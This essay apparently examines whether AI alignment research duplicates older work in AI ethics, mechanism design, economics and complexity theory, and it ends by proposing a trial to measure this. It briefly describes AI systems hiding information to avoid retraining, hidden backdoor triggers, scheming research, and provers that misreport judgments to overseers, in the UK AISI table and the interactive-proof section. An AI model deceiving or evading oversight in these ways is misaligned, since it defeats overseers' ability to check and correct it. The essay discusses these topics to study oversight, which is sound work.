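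Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same group. Roytburg and Miller also report that links between the two communities depend on very few people. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of collaboration between safety and ethics researchers. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration would exist without any divide. The distance between researchers is better evidence of separation, since only 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs were within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels. This gap is moderate, however, and 51% of these authors were mixed.

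*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines how AI ethics papers discuss AI safety and how safety papers discuss ethics. It covers 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from 35 labs and individual researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how much it engages with the other field and how far it integrates the two fields' ideas. A score below 3 counted as low.

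| Category | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| disengagement | low | low | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| compartmentalized coexistence | low | high | 72 |
| critical bridging | high | high | 59 |
| radical confrontation | high | low | 32 |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage with the tensions between the fields, but the scores can't detect a refusal. A paper about noisy data that has no reason to mention ethics gets the same label as one that deliberately avoids the subject. 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field.

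The scores are also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves. Their agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures don't come from an independent check.

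### Separate work and repeated work

Two groups duplicate work if they answer the same question and the second answer adds nothing to the first. A second answer can be worth having as a check on the first. People who know each other well can still repeat each other's work, and groups that never cite each other may be asking different questions. For example, some ethics researchers study whether people can appeal against an automated decision, while some safety researchers study agents that tamper with their own rewards. Neither group would save much work by reading the other's research.

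Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found topics where AI ethics and AI safety researchers could duplicate each other's work. Both groups study distribution shift, though ethics researchers focus on its effect on fairness and safety researchers on its effect on performance. Both also use saliency maps and autoencoders to explain models. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers in parallel fields can rediscover each other's concepts without citing them, but they don't count any cases.

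Papers that engage with both fields also tend to be about values and governance. About 20% of the disengaged papers dealt with adversarial robustness (a model's resistance to deliberately misleading inputs), but none of the 59 papers in the "critical bridging" group did. So the fields engage with each other least on technical topics, where a repeated method would be easiest to recognize.

Both studies leave out the fields that matter most for the terms alignment researchers have coined. A researcher could co-author papers only with safety colleagues, never mention AI ethics, and still make good use of control theory.

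### Sixty years of parallel research

Mechanism design provides clearer evidence of duplication. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) compares it with active systems theory, which Vladimir Burkov and colleagues developed at the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow from 1969. Researchers in both traditions studied how to set rules for participants with their own goals, but the two groups did not cite each other in the early years.

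In one problem that both solved, three experts rate a project from 0 to 10 and the result is their average. Their honest ratings are 2, 5 and 9, and each wants the result to be as close as possible to their own rating. If everyone is honest, the result is 5.33. But the third expert can raise it by saying 10, and the first can lower it by saying 0. If both do so, the second expert gets exactly the result they want by saying 5:

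> (0 + 5 + 10) / 3 = 5

Burkov's school found a rule that gives the same result and leaves nobody with a reason to lie. It takes the median of the three ratings and two fixed numbers, 3.33 and 6.67. The five numbers are 2, 3.33, 5, 6.67 and 9, so the median is 5, and it stays 5 if the third expert says 10 instead of 9. In mechanism design, Hervé Moulin described the same family of rules and called the fixed numbers "phantom voters".

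Another example is Burkov's *fair play principle*, which gives each participant the plan that would be best for them if their report were true, so that they have no reason to misreport. Burkov published it between 1969 and 1971, before economists stated the revelation principle, which also lets a designer rely on honest reports. The two principles are not identical. Burkov's school proved that fair play is the best policy when there is one participant, and for some kinds of problem when there are several, but not in general.

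Crosswalks between mechanism design and Burkov's Moscow school date back to the 1990s. A detailed comparison appeared in 2021, and Novikov adds a dictionary of about 30 pairs of terms. The school's main textbook came out in English in 2013, yet Novikov reports that the core literature on mechanism design still does not cite the school's English editions. Even the economists who analyzed the Soviet system of production targets and bonuses did not cite the school, and its 2021 survey did not cite them.

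Novikov now leads that school and has an interest in seeing it recognized. The earlier comparisons came from the same school, so many economists may never have seen them. The Cold War and the language barrier also made this separation more extreme than the one between alignment and economics. Still, the case shows that a good dictionary can exist for years without changing whom people cite.

V. I. Danilov, another Russian researcher, had more success. He wrote in the terms of mechanism design and published in international journals, and one of his theorems is now part of the field's core. One case can't prove much, but researchers may reach another field more easily by publishing there using its terms than by supplying a crosswalk.

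Separation may also have helped by preserving worst-case methods. Economists usually assigned probabilities to whatever a designer didn't know, while Burkov's Moscow school planned for the worst case. Mechanism designers didn't adopt worst-case methods systematically until the 2000s. If the groups had merged in 1970, economists might have adopted those methods 30 years earlier, or the Moscow school might have dropped them in favor of probabilities.

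### What followed from particular translations

In alignment, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Muehlhauser said in 2012 that people had been discussing timeless decision theory for years, but that nobody seemed to have noticed Spohn's work until he and another reader separately came across it that summer. Yudkowsky had already written up his theory by then, so the discovery came too late to save him any effort. It might not have saved much, because the two theories are only partly equivalent. The 2023 paper that uses Spohn's equilibria to model cooperation did import a concept, but it appeared eleven years after Muehlhauser's list and may owe nothing to it.

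Muehlhauser's better example was Benja Fallenstein, who later helped write the corrigibility paper. Fallenstein had published a post on updateless decision theory, a relative of timeless decision theory, and Yudkowsky had praised the post as original research. According to Muehlhauser, Fallenstein said the idea had clicked after reading a paper on uncertainty about logical facts, which Muehlhauser had linked to in an earlier post. The link helped produce new research, but Muehlhauser doesn't describe anyone avoiding duplicated work because of it.

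Muehlhauser expected most readers to ignore his references, but a few to make a sizable difference because of them. If he is right, average citation counts would miss most of the benefit.

The comparison between rewards and contracts has led to more work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed it in 2018, mainly as a way of thinking about the alignment problem. In 2026, Bergemann and colleagues published theorems about incentives for AI agents. They thank Gillian Hadfield for conversations, and the public program that gave them a grant recommends the 2018 paper to economists, which suggests that the two papers are connected. Bergemann and colleagues are experts in mechanism design and didn't need a translation to find their own field's theorems, but one could help them by describing the AI problem in terms they could work with.

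Researchers can also learn from another field's mistakes. Transformer's article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a paper that compares research on AI scheming with research from 50 years ago on language in apes. The ape research suffered from confirmation bias and insularity, and the paper warns that people who already worry about rogue AI may read too much into a model's behavior. If safety researchers have redesigned experiments in response, they may have avoided repeating an old mistake, but a count of duplicated results wouldn't show this.

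### Why the isolation persists

One reason for the isolation is that publishing papers takes time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that someone who expects artificial general intelligence within two years may feel there is no time to write papers.

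Publishing habits matter too. In 2023 David Krueger, now an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities tended to give for not publishing in traditional machine learning venues. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were busy with other things and nobody wanted to do it.

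Funding has also kept the community together. US federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment, so nonprofits rely on a small circle of donors. The best known is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI. It is also Transformer's main funder.

Academics also kept their distance. Krueger says most dismissed alignment as very fringe until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, the interpretability researcher who co-wrote *Mechanistic?*, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. AI companies add another barrier. A former OpenAI employee described a large review process in which policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for anything unflattering, and said it affected which projects people were willing to start.

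Some researchers defend the isolation as efficient. Alex Altair, who was hiring for a small research team, said it is much easier to hire someone he already knows than to vet a stranger from the internet. Peer review in computer science is slow and often poor, and some overworked reviewers pass the job to ChatGPT. Authors can get detailed comments quickly on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where anyone can read the discussion for free.

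These are good reasons for publishing without waiting for a conference, but they don't excuse skipping a search for earlier work that can take an afternoon. A better defense is that learning another field's notation may take longer than repeating a short derivation, which may be true of a single lemma but is hardly true of a research program.

Language models are also making the search easier. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), an experimental paper on training language models, used AI to find relevant literature, which people then read. A model trained on text from both fields might supply an older name for an idea without a crosswalk, but only if someone suspects that the older name exists and asks for it.

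### Translation by funding

In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, launched the Alignment Project, a fund that began with over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. Crosswalks like Muehlhauser's direct alignment researchers to older literature, whereas UK AISI mostly described alignment problems to specialists in other fields. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* covers 11 areas, from cryptography to cognitive science, and explains that the institute deliberately chose areas it thought the AI safety community underrated.

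UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* and UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* show what this kind of translation looks like. Some of their questions, in simplified form, are:

| Worry about AI | Question for specialists | Field |
|---|---|---|
| A model may be able to do things that nobody foresaw. | How should a principal set incentives without knowing every action open to the agent? | economics |
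| A model may hide information so that developers don't retrain it. | What will a sender reveal if its preferences can change in response to what it does? | economics |
| People can't check the work of a more capable system. | When can a weak verifier rely on a strong but untrusted prover? | complexity theory |
| A hidden trigger may make a model misbehave. | Are there functions that we can defend against triggers but can't learn efficiently? | complexity theory |

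UK AISI also tells economists where one of their theorems stops applying. In 2015 Gabriel Carroll showed that a principal who doesn't know everything an agent might do should use a *linear contract*, which pays the agent a fixed share of the output. Suppose a mine owner knows one method of mining that yields $1,000 of gold and costs the miner $50 in effort. If the miner gets 20% of the gold, this method is worth $200 − $50 = $150 to the miner. The miner will switch to an unknown method only if it is worth at least as much, so it must yield at least $750 of gold, because 20% of $750 is $150. The owner therefore keeps at least 80% of $750, or $600, whichever method the miner uses.

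The guarantee assumes that no action could severely harm the principal. If the unknown method yields $2,000 of gold but does $10,000 of damage to the owner's other property, the miner will choose it and leave the owner worse off. UK AISI doesn't want to assume that AI could never take such actions, so it asks economists for the best contract when they are possible. This puts the methods test to practical use, since an economist can see what carries over and what still needs a proof.

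According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, and by then total funding had grown to £27 million. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government's February 20, 2026 announcement of the grants, says they went to projects in eight countries. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, put around $12 million into technical alignment and oversight the year before the launch.

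The number of applications shows that the questions and the money reached many people, some of whom may already have worked on alignment. UK AISI also offers grantees an alignment researcher to discuss their ideas with, which a table cannot provide. In February, UK AISI expected to take applications for another round of the program that summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar program in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

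### An imported proof

Bergemann and colleagues' framework is one early result. Another came from complexity theory and cryptography, where an *interactive proof* is an exchange in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that something is true. If the prover is an AI system and the verifier is a person, this looks much like the problem of supervising a system more capable than its overseers.

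Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, explain why the older theorems don't carry over directly to AI tasks. The theorems assume that the computation has an exact mathematical description, but AI tasks often depend on human judgment or the contents of the web, which have none. Complexity theorists represent such sources as an *oracle*, a box that can be queried but not inspected. A theorem *relativizes* if it still holds when a computation can query an oracle. The most famous theorem about interactive proofs does not relativize, and UK AISI's alignment team had said that a result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

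Since 2018, researchers had avoided this obstacle with *debate*, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Debate assumes that the two systems are equally capable and that one is truthful. Chen and colleagues looked for a method that needs only one system. Others had already proved that no such method can cover every task. If the result depends on all the oracle's answers, the verifier has to check them all.

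They therefore designed methods for particular cases. In one, the computation is *robust*, meaning that the result stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. Suppose an AI system reaches a verdict on an archive by using 1,000 human judgments, and the verdict would stay the same if up to 5% of them changed. If the system misreported more than 5%, a person who checked 90 at random would have less than a 1% chance of missing every false one, because 0.95⁹⁰ is about 0.0099. The full method must also, among other things, stop the system from changing its answers during the exchange, so the system commits to a kind of summary of them at the start.

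Many tasks aren't robust in this sense. Chen and colleagues begin with the example of a long legal contract, which a single bad clause can ruin. They suggest that redundancy, such as putting the same question to several people, could make many tasks robust.

This is a clear case of an imported method, but it also created new work. Matching "AI system" to "prover" didn't make the existing theorems apply, so the researchers had to prove their own. Other researchers have started to use the result. By October 2026, *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) had cited it alongside cryptography papers and a post from the Alignment Forum.

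Some of the funded work involves no translation. For example, the Alignment Project helped fund *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, whose experiments are ordinary machine learning. Counting all 60 projects as imports from other fields would therefore overstate what the program has done for translation.

### A study that could settle the question

A better study would start with citations but estimate how they would have changed without the crosswalks. Researchers could take alignment terms that someone paired with an older term on a known date, and match each with a similar alignment term that nobody had paired. Suppose the share of papers citing the older field rises from 5% to 12% for the paired terms and from 5% to 9% for the unpaired terms. The crosswalks would then account for about 3 percentage points of the 7-point rise, if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same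 way. The count should include forum posts, since much alignment research appears there first.

Citations don't measure duplication, so specialists would also have to read the work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared their two collections using *text embeddings*, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The same technique could find pairs of papers that seem to make the same claim in different words. Specialists in both fields who haven't been told which terms had a crosswalk could then judge whether the later result adds anything.

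Researchers would have to track projects from before publication to find the ones that were dropped. A funder could ask a specialist from the nearest host field to write a short note on earlier work for a randomly chosen half of its applicants. It could then record which applicants changed their plans, imported a method or withdrew, and have independent experts assess the finished projects two years later.

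If 10% of projects normally repeat old work and the notes cut this to 5%, such a trial would need about 430 projects in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The total of about 860 is more than 14 times the number of projects the Alignment Project funded in its first round. Changes of plan should be more common and so easier to study. If the notes raised the share of applicants who changed their plans from 10% to 30%, about 60 in each group would be enough, for a total slightly above the 101 that the Alignment Project shortlisted.

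The trial should also test Yudkowsky's worry that pairings mislead readers. When an applicant drops a project because of a note, the experts should check whether the earlier work answered the applicant's question. If it didn't, the translation led the applicant to drop work that nobody else had done.
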